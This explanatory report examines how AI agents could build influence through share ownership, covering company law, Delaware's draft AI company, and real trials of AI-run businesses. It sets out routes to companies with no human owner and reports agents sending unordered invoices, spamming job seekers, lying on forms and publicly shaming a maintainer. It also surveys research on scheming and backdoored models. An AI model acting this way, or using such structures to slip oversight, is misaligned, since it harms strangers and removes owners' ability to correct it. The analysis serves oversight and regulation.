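# Detecting an AI system's accumulation of influence through ownership stakes

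## What does it mean for an AI system to gain influence by owning shares?

Anyone who owns enough shares in a company has some say in what it does. An AI agent (an AI system that acts over many steps with little human review) could choose which shares to buy, cast the votes that come with them, and write to the companies' managers. If it did this across many companies, it could steer them, whether or not any person had decided that it should. Nobody has confirmed a case, but the possibility interests regulators, who want to know who controls a company, and researchers who study how people might lose control of AI systems.

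An AI agent can gain influence through shares it doesn't own. An AI-directed stake is a shareholding for which an AI agent in practice makes the decisions about buying, selling or voting the shares, regardless of who legally owns them.

### What a share confers

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025) is a non-binding standard that governments use as a model for company law. It lists what comes with a share in a publicly traded company. The holder can sell the share, receives part of the profits, and can lose no more than the sum invested. The holder also has a right to information about the company and a right to influence it, mainly by voting at general meetings.

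Shareholders vote on who sits on the board of directors, on changes to the company's founding documents, on issues of new shares and on exceptional deals such as a sale of the whole company. The board sets strategy and picks the managers, who do the rest. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors without giving a reason, though they normally need one if the directors serve staggered terms. *The Delaware Way*, on the state's website, explains that directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, so a director may not serve one large holder at the others' expense. Even a majority owner therefore has only indirect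 control, in that it cannot order a factory to close but can replace the people who refuse to close it.

Under United States law, shareholders can also inspect a company's books, compete for board seats, and contact the board and management directly, according to a guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Private contact that a shareholder uses to change what a firm's managers or directors do is called engagement. It leaves much less of a public trace than a vote.

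Companies can hold shares too. A company that controls another is its parent, and the company it controls is its subsidiary. A holding company does little except own shares in other companies. The OECD says the freedom to set up related companies and move assets into them is useful for business, but warns that people can abuse it if there are no checks. A chain of such companies can also give whoever is at the top more control than their investment would suggest.

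The word "owner" is therefore ambiguous. The legal owner is the person or company named as holder of the shares. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, possibly through other companies or people. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets international standards on beneficial ownership. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help countries give their authorities accurate information on the "true owners of companies". The definitions in the Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) explicitly limit ultimate beneficial owners to natural persons, so under them an AI agent can never be one, however much it decides.

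### Who owns and who decides

An AI agent could come to direct a stake in at least three situations, and the law names a different owner in each.

In a managed portfolio, the agent decides how to invest a client's money and vote the shares, within any limits the client or the investment adviser has set. The legal owner is the client, or a fund or bank that holds the shares for the client. The nearest real example is JPMorgan's asset management arm, which in January 2026 stopped using proxy advisers, the outside firms that research shareholder votes and recommend how to cast them. According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, the replacement is an AI-powered system called Proxy IQ that covers all aspects of the firm's voting process in the United States. The firm manages more than $4.5 trillion according to ESG Today, or more than $7 trillion according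 to *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026). Torrenzano says the firm relies "solely" on the platform, but Private Banker International reports that it will also rely on its internal stewardship team. If that team makes the final choice, these are not AI-directed stakes. They would become AI-directed if the team's approval turned into a formality, and an outsider who saw only the votes could not easily detect the change.

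The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, said in December 2026 that advisers remain responsible for voting decisions even when they use proxy advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). The same presumably applies when the advice comes from software. Guidance issued the same week may matter more for influence. It lets firms that run index funds abstain, pass the vote through to their clients, or use mirror voting, which copies the proportions in which everyone else voted (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Suppose index funds hold 40% of a firm and all of them abstain or mirror. A holder with 10% then casts 10 of the 60 votes that decide the outcome, or about 17%. This gives more influence to holders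 who still vote, and an AI agent could easily be one of them because reading every proposal takes it little effort.

In an AI-run company, an AI agent makes the daily decisions in place of human managers. When such a company buys shares in other firms, it legally owns those shares itself, because a company is a legal person and can own property. Human shareholders own the AI-run company, and under a law like Delaware's, a human board is responsible for it. The agent decides what to buy and how to vote, and the board might do no more than approve. The ownership is lawful and perhaps not even secret, but an outsider could not tell from the share register that no manager chose the purchase.

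The remaining situation involves concealment, through a nominee or a false identity. A nominee is a person or firm that holds shares or office in its own name on behalf of someone else, and nominees are a routine part of company law in many places. The FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, explains that a nominee shareholder votes on the instructions of a "nominator" and receives dividends on the nominator's behalf, although the nominee is the legal owner. If an AI agent sent the instructions, the nominee might not know, because software and people can both send instructions by email. Even an honest nominee would have no correct name to record, because the FSRC defines a nominator as an individual, a group or a legal person, and an AI agent is none of these. A false identity is worse, because the register shows someone who does not exist or never agreed to be listed, and a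 court may have to establish who owns the shares.

### Whose ends the influence serves

An AI agent can direct a stake for different purposes. Ordinarily the stake serves the agent's human principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. A pension fund that gets higher dividends through an agent's votes, for example, is using the agent as a tool. But the principal can also be hidden. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns of "secret loyalties", AI systems that appear to serve society at large but advance the interests of one person or a small group wherever they operate. The page's evidence that this is feasible is indirect. Anthropic researchers trained language models with hidden triggers for hostile behaviour, and the triggers survived standard safety training. The experiment did not involve shareholdings.

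Influence could also serve a goal that nobody gave the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss instructions that developers want agents to handle, such as "go make $1 million" from a starting sum of $100,000. No such instruction spells out everything the user wants, just as no contract covers every contingency, and training fills the gaps in ways that developers cannot fully inspect. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". One of their examples is a language model that researchers trained only to write insecure code, but which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. By analogy, an agent rewarded for good returns might develop a tendency to hold on to capital, and then vote against directors who planned to replace it. This hypothetical agent could look like a good investor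 for a long time.

An AI system can gain influence as a by-product of pursuing an ordinary goal. An agent told to earn profits for a manufacturer might buy 15% of a supplier to secure deliveries, then a stake in the supplier's main customer to get useful information. Each purchase is within its instructions and may be sensible. After enough of them, the agent has influence across a whole industry, even though nobody intended this.

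People who study catastrophic risk also worry about hidden human principals; 80,000 Hours counts a power grab by a small group as a major threat to everyone else. But others can sue, arrest, bargain with or outlive the person behind the holdings. When the goal is the agent's own, there is no such person, and each new holding gives the agent more means to resist correction. When influence is a by-product, there may not even be a wrongdoer, and so no obvious moment for anyone to step in.

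### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the by-product worry. It argues that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Only the part about firms and capital is relevant here.

The economy serves people because firms need them as customers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour take about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more to keep the economy serving people than deliberate steering through boycotts or strikes. AI can weaken the dependence by replacing workers, so that less income reaches households, and by taking over decisions about capital, such as whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to use.

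If AI systems decide faster and better, competition pushes firms to hand decisions to them, because a firm that insists on human approval for each decision falls behind and loses investors to firms that don't. This can happen even if no one wants the overall result. Firms that profit from handing decisions to AI can also spend the profits on lobbying for rules that let them hand over more. In the milder outcome, people stay rich through their own shares or government transfers but direct less and less of what the economy does. In the severe outcome, AI-driven businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

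Kulveit and colleagues argue that human shareholders might not keep control of AI-run companies, even though they could vote out a board that stopped serving them. Their reasons are that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee, and that owners who order a slowdown give up money. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. Millidge's example is England's landed aristocracy, which lost ground to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the wealth.

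The reply about speed is convincing for daily operations but much weaker for shareholder votes, because board elections and mergers come up rarely and slowly enough for people to think about them. Shareholder meetings remain a working check on AI-run companies if people cast those votes. But if AI agents cast them on behalf of funds without close human review, AI systems are overseeing AI-run companies, and the human owners have kept little more than the profits. This is a reason to care about AI-directed stakes even when they are all lawful and profitable.

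*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument but doesn't measure how far any of this has gone. The strongest formal support may be a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster. When buyers cannot reliably tell mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. The result is this extreme largely because the model is simple, but it does identify people's inability to tell the machines apart as a condition that leads to the failure.

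Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI ownership of assets as one remedy. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Enforcing a limit would also require a way to find the stakes that AI systems direct.

### What detection has to establish

Detecting an AI system's influence through ownership involves three findings that rest on different evidence. The first, existence, is that someone holds a certain share of a certain firm. The second, linkage, is that one party is behind several stakes. The third, attribution, is that this party is an AI agent.

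Suppose three shell companies (companies with no significant business of their own) each own 4% of a listed firm in a country where owners must report holdings of 5% or more. A share register or a bank's records could establish that these holdings exist. Evidence that one party controls all three might come from a common source of money, or from votes and trades that match too closely for chance. That party would then have a combined holding of 12%, which it should have reported. Neither finding would be evidence that an AI is involved, because a human investor could have built the same structure. Attributing the holdings to an AI system requires evidence of how the instructions were produced, such as payments for computing or records of the agent's activity.

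Attribution can also be possible without the other two. A fund may announce that an AI agent manages its portfolio while nobody knows what else that agent controls. In general, though, attribution has the fewest existing records to draw on. People have birth records and companies have registration numbers, but Hadfield and Koh point out that no comparable identity and registration system exists for AI agents. They discuss tying each agent to a registered human or firm that is responsible for it, and giving agents their own legal personhood. Either would create a searchable record.

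Two AI agents built on the same model may buy the same shares on the same day for unrelated clients simply because they reason alike. They count as one party only if they share instructions or money, or coordinate with each other. Without such a link, their matching purchases are misleading, though the companies whose shares they buy may face the same pressure either way.

When influence builds up as a by-product across thousands of separate agents, linkage checks could come back negative every time even if the total is large. Detecting it requires measuring the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

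## Can an AI system legally own or direct a stake in a company?

American law does not let an AI agent own shares in its own name, but a person or company can own shares and let an AI agent make the decisions about them. Some lawyers also think a person could set up a company, put software in control of it and then leave, so that no human owns it.

### Why software cannot be the legal owner

Only a legal person can own shares. Legal persons include human beings and organisations, such as companies, that can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Software is property that legal persons own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a machine cannot be an author under copyright law, partly because the law gives authors property and machines cannot own any. The case was about a picture, but the point about property also applies to shares.

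The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Unlike a human broker, an AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. When it places an order, the law treats the order as the user's.

An AI agent that directs a stake needs a legal person to hold the shares. The holder could be an ordinary investor who delegates the decisions, or a company designed for software to run.

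### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described the most radical design in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. Members can set most of an LLC's internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

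1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. The person transfers to the company whatever the algorithm needs, such as money, computers and the software itself.
4. The person withdraws, and nobody takes their place.

The company is a legal person, though the software never becomes one. The company's own rules require it to follow the software's decisions, so if the software decides to buy shares, the company buys and owns them.

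The last step is contentious. Under the *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), a model law that many states have adopted with changes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot override, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can override it and let the company continue. In case a court disagrees, two LLCs can each become the sole member of the other as a fallback. Both then have a member, as the law requires, but neither has a human one. This is the simplest form of circular ownership, in which companies own one another so that the chain of owners returns to its start.

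*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) rejects Bayern's reading, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The model law defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whether one can still govern a company with no members. The 90-day period also makes more sense as time for heirs to find a new member after the last one dies than as a rule that a founder can cancel in advance. In support of Bayern's reading, American LLC statutes give members wide freedom of contract, and courts often enforce operating agreements as written. The fallback, in which two companies own each other, avoids the objection about missing members. To strike it down, a court would have to look through the two companies and hold that their mutual ownership is a sham.

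In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts that the method could work and thinks it would attract criminals, because nobody would be left to punish. LoPucki also doubts that states would forbid it, since they compete for company registrations and the fees they bring.

No court is known to have ruled on such a company. It would also have trouble buying shares, because banks and brokers normally ask who owns and controls a company before they open an account. If it got an account anyway, it would be the hardest kind of AI-run company to correct, because nobody would have the power to amend its agreement or replace its software, and only a court or the state could shut it down.

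The idea has nonetheless influenced lawmakers. According to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, a 2023 paper in *Science* argued that the existing laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI from running a company. John Nay, who co-wrote the paper and is chief executive of Norm Ai, is now helping Delaware write a law on the subject.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's plans matter because in 2022 the state was home to 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the proposal by the law firm Fasken. Work began in 2025 with a joint resolution on an AI "sandbox", a trial in which regulators relax some rules for approved firms and supervise them. The resolution could not create the sandbox by itself, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*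 (2025), so the state had to draft a bill.

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a Delaware General Assembly draft dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of legal person, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision". The agent would run the business and have to keep a signed record of every action it takes. It would own nothing itself, because the property would belong to the AIC.

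Each AIC has exactly one member, who puts in the money and receives the profits. The member can be a human being or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, also describe the member as "a person or an entity" in a commentary (Fortune, 2026). During the trial, however, only organisations could apply, and the applicant must become the member, so a human being who wanted an AIC would first have to form a company to own it.

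The member can read all the AIC's records, change the AI agent's abilities and training, and dissolve the AIC at any time. If the AIC has no manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. An AIC also dissolves if it has no member, so Bayern's main route does not work for this type of company. But the draft does not require the member to approve or even read the agent's decisions, so an inattentive member could leave an agent to buy and vote shares for months.

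If the member supplies enough capital, they are not liable for the AIC's debts or actions. The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by at least a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or in safe securities that mature within three months. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it were $1 million, and an AIC with no debts held $1 million in cash and $9 million in shares. The AIC would meet both minimums even if the shares became worthless. If it had borrowed $8 million to buy them, a fall of more than $1 million in their price would oblige the member to put in more money. The rule therefore limits borrowing much more than share ownership.

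The shield fails if the member uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. It also fails if the member lets the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. As a further safeguard, Fasken describes limits written into the agent's software that the agent must check before it acts. The June draft does not require such limits, but it does require applicants to show that they can shut the agent down.

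The state would have to start the sandbox within six months of the bill becoming law, and the sandbox would last 30 months from that start date. Each test could run for up to 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. When an AIC dissolves, it pays its debts and gives what remains to its member. A stake that an AI agent had built up would then pass to the member, along with its voting rights.

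### What outsiders would learn

An AIC would have to identify itself to the firms it deals with. Its name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. Before interacting with a business partner, it would have to disclose who its member is, its registration number, the member's protection from liability and the date the test ends. It would also have to state where complaints can be made and that Delaware does not endorse the product.

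These duties fit a supply contract better than a share purchase. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange does not normally meet the seller. If the broker counts as the business partner, the AIC could satisfy the rule by informing the broker. The company whose shares the AIC bought is not a party to the sale, so this rule would not require the AIC to inform it.

The public could see the AIC's founding certificate, which names the member, describes the purpose of the business and states that an AI agent manages it. No ordinary company has to file such a statement. But the records that participants give to the sandbox's supervisors would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) raises this as a problem for transparency and accountability. The supervisors could share the records with other American agencies and foreign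 regulators, so the exemption would hinder journalists and researchers more than the authorities. The exemption is also somewhat at odds with an assurance reported by Government Technology. Patrick Callahan, a member of the state's AI Commission, said the sandbox would involve regulators "and the public" from the start.

### Could an AIC own other companies?

Nothing in the draft stops an AIC from owning shares. It may pursue any lawful purpose except banking and do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose. An AIC whose stated purpose was to invest in manufacturers could buy and vote shares in them. It could not become a director of a Delaware corporation, because directors must be human, but it could help elect them. An ordinary LLC can have another company as its manager, so an AIC could buy an LLC outright and run it.

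The main limit is the committee that admits firms to the sandbox. Its voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. The committee could refuse an application to build up shareholdings. The supervisors could expel a firm whose AIC went beyond the approved plan, and could also act against conduct "otherwise contrary to public policy", which would give them wide discretion.

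The member of an AIC can be another company, but not another AIC. This prevents one AIC from directly owning another, but does not clearly prevent indirect ownership. An AIC could own an ordinary LLC, which could then apply to become the member of a second AIC. The text would allow this because the LLC is not itself an AIC, even if an AIC owns it.

The same gap could leave an AIC with no human owner. Suppose a woman owns an LLC, and the LLC is the member of an AIC. She then sells the LLC to the AIC. The AIC then owns its own member, and no human owns either company, much as in Bayern's fallback. The draft controls transfers of the member's interest in the AIC, but it has no rule about who may own the member. A human contact would still have to deal with the state, and the supervisors could use their discretion to dissolve the AIC. But they would first have to notice the sale, which the AIC's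 public certificate would not reveal because the member's name would stay the same. A rule that a human must ultimately own every AIC would close the gap, although enforcing it would depend on records of beneficial owners.

### The case for the bill and the opposition to it

The bill has not formally entered the legislature. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that it was still a draft, and Fasken expects legislators to take it up when they return in January 2027.

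Supporters argue that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a recognised company would make their actions traceable and give injured people someone to sue. Spotlight Delaware reports that they also want to use the sandbox to learn how autonomous businesses operate. The state also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. This lends some support to LoPucki's worry about competition between states, though the early revenue from AICs would be tiny.

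The liability shield has drawn the most criticism. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called it excessively generous and poorly justified, TechSpot reports. An owner who gains from an agent's risky decisions but can lose only the capital invested has less reason to supervise it. Ordinary limited liability has the same effect, but an ordinary company also has human managers whom a court can hold personally responsible. Fasken also notes the objection that AICs are a "solution in search of a problem" because AI can already work inside companies that humans run. Quinn's example of an AI-run shop in San Francisco supports this, since the shop opened in April 2026 without any new type of company. Stan points out a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the programme promoted it together with the head of a firm that is building it.

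James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. He asked for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's part in the plan, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI projects, according to TechSpot. The committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, cites "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office replied only that it was reviewing the letter.

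Stakes held by AICs would be among the easier AI-directed stakes to detect, because each AIC would have a label, a named member and a log of the agent's actions. But an owner who wanted to hide an AI agent's role would have no reason to choose an AIC, since an ordinary LLC requires none of these.

### Argentina, and the states that refuse personhood

A proposal for non-human corporations also appeared in Argentina in 2026, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari criticised it. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, but humans have always made their decisions. A corporation without humans would have the same rights to buy, sue and own, but software would make its decisions. How much this matters for shareholdings depends on whether a human must own the corporation. One that a human must own and can dissolve resembles Delaware's AIC, while one that can own itself resembles Bayern's memberless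 company, though with the state's approval.

Several American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

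These laws do little about AI-directed stakes. They prevent an AI agent from being registered as a shareholder, which it could not be anyway. They do not stop a Utah company from buying shares on an AI agent's advice, even if it follows that advice every time. They probably would not block a Delaware AIC either, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Idaho's courts could treat an AIC as an ordinary company from another state without granting personhood to any AI.

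Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A ban on control could cover AI-directed stakes, which a ban on AI personhood does not. But the state would have to decide how much human review is enough for a person to count as being in control. For example, a fund manager who approves 500 trades a day with one click is formally in control of all of them. To enforce the ban, an inspector would need to know how the manager reached each decision, and could not learn that from the trades themselves.

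### Delegation, which needs no new law

An investor can have an AI agent direct a stake without using any of these new companies. The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000) provides that a contract does not lose its legal effect merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Share purchases are therefore valid even if software chooses the shares and places the orders. The investor is the legal owner and is responsible for what the software does.

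For years, funds have openly used AI systems to pick shares, which is close to letting them direct a stake. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened to investors in 2017, used a model running on IBM's Watson system to pick American shares, while human portfolio managers remained responsible for the fund. Regulators have generally also required a person to be responsible for automated trading. Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, has required people at its member firms who design or direct trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. The rule identifies a responsible person but does not require that person to approve each trade.

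Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder authorise another "person" to vote by proxy, meaning on the shareholder's behalf, so an AI agent cannot formally hold a proxy. It can still decide how to vote and fill in the form, which the shareholder or an employee then submits. A 2003 SEC rule requires professional advisers that vote for clients to have written policies designed to ensure that they vote in their clients' best interest, but it does not require a human to read each proposal.

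JPMorgan's switch from proxy advisers to Proxy IQ is therefore lawful, but the headlines overstate what the reports of it support. The reports conflict on the role of the firm's own staff, so they establish only that an AI tool took over work that outside analysts used to do, not that it casts votes no employee has considered.

The volume of votes makes meaningful human review difficult. Suppose a firm must vote on 50,000 proposals in a season of 60 working days, and ten employees check the AI's recommendations. Each employee would have to check about 83 proposals in an eight-hour day, spending less than six minutes on each. They could study a few contested mergers closely and decide those votes themselves if they accepted the AI's recommendations on most director elections almost automatically. The AI would then in practice decide the routine votes.

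## Are current AI systems able or inclined to build up economic influence?

In published trials, AI agents that ran real businesses have lost money, so they are currently unlikely to earn enough to buy large stakes. They could still manage stakes that people pay for. Some agents have billed strangers, lied or attacked real computer systems while pursuing a task, but nobody has confirmed a case of an agent gathering money or shares for its own ends.

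### Agents in charge of real businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real jobs, has run several of the best-known trials. In Project Vend (2025), the company and Anthropic connected the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a vending machine in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit, as Willison describes in *Project Vend* (2025). The model could search the web and take notes, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in, and that the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of earning money. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

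In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card. Luna had to open the shop and make a profit while spending less than $100,000, though the founders did not expect to make much money. SFist (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready but failed to schedule any staff for opening day. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). After five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes.

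Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's blog, Luna reported making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking harder questions to a human "Board". SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision, and a shop worker told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". The human accounts are probably more reliable, since a language model's description of its own work can be wrong. If they are right, Luna only partly runs the shop.

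In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three leading models each thought up and ran five real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send sales messages to strangers. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

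| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable found buyers for building-permit reports and funeral programmes, but spent heavily on advertisements to reach them. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on those advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. The test was harsh, since many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours. Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

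Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with fewer rules. Seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and instructions to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the agent started with an existing phone app. In 24 hours, it spent about $100 of its $350 and raised the number of users from 61 to 66, but brought in no new revenue.

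Agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It may face dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older version of the model that sold nothing in the real trial, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The best score has risen by about $822 a month as developers have released new models.

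The most likely reason for the gap is that simulated customers turn up by themselves, in numbers that depend on things like price, season and weather. The agents in the real trials had to find customers, which an investor does not need to do, and they mostly failed.

### What the trials leave untested

None of these trials was designed to test investing, so they are better evidence of whether an agent could earn the money for a stake than of whether it could manage one. Buying shares takes only money and a brokerage account, and an index fund earns average returns without any skill. A 5% stake in a listed firm worth $200 million costs $10 million. An agent that started with $1,000 and doubled its money every year would need more than 13 years to afford that stake, but a pension fund could put $10 million under the agent's direction in a day.

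The trials are also far too short to show whether an agent can hold a strategy for years. Luna's shop, the longest-running trial, has already exposed a problem with memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written itself. A shareholder who wants to replace a board over three annual elections has to remember the plan, and the reasons for it, throughout. Keeping better written records might solve this, but the agent's owner may replace the underlying model several times in those years, and a new model might interpret the same records differently.

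Agents' general weaknesses also suggest they may not be good at building influence through share ownership. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that agents struggle most with long-range planning and with work that is hard to check. They do well at programming partly because errors show up quickly. Share ownership gives much slower feedback, since it may take years to find out whether a new director was a good choice, and by then many other things will have affected the company.

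None of these agents has had to deal with a board of directors. The closest they have come is bargaining with suppliers and interviewing job applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at an Andon Labs café advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by telephone and made job offers by itself. Unlike job applicants, who want to please the caller, directors have lawyers and may have strong reasons to resist. The agent that gave away its vending machine's inventory suggests that a skilled negotiator could talk an agent out of its position. But that was a 2025 system, and the best models now make money in a simulation where some suppliers try to exploit them.

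### Are agents inclined to gather influence?

An agent may be able to build up influence but have no tendency to do so unless asked. The Bottleneck Labs trial is useful to examine because its agents had real money and very few rules.

Some agents behaved badly. After email providers blocked its marketing messages, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the agent called this "a legitimate sales action". An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of hundreds of job seekers and sent them repeated advertisements. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and stopped both agents.

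Yet almost all the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours without a break. An agent with a strong drive to accumulate money would presumably have used that time. The behaviour looks more like carelessness about other people while pursuing an assigned goal than a desire for wealth.

Models also differ in their willingness to lie. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. The lie is small, but an agent would need to tell similar ones to open a brokerage account under a false identity.

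The largest collection of incidents from ordinary use comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. It looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each one out of 9 for evidence of scheming. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least 5.

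The 183,420 posts already looked suspicious, and nobody knows how many uneventful conversations took place over the same months, so the 698 cases don't show how often AI systems scheme. The cases are also "scheming-related", so they include some where a system disobeyed openly or hid something harmless. Most of them, 516, got the lowest qualifying score, which can mean partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. None scored 9, and the researchers found no catastrophic case. They tried to filter out faked screenshots but may have missed some.

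The trend may be more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the increase, though wider use of agents might explain much of it. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Observatory later counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's figure. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year up to that point.

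The highest-scoring incident in the original count is relevant to corporate influence. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer by name. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

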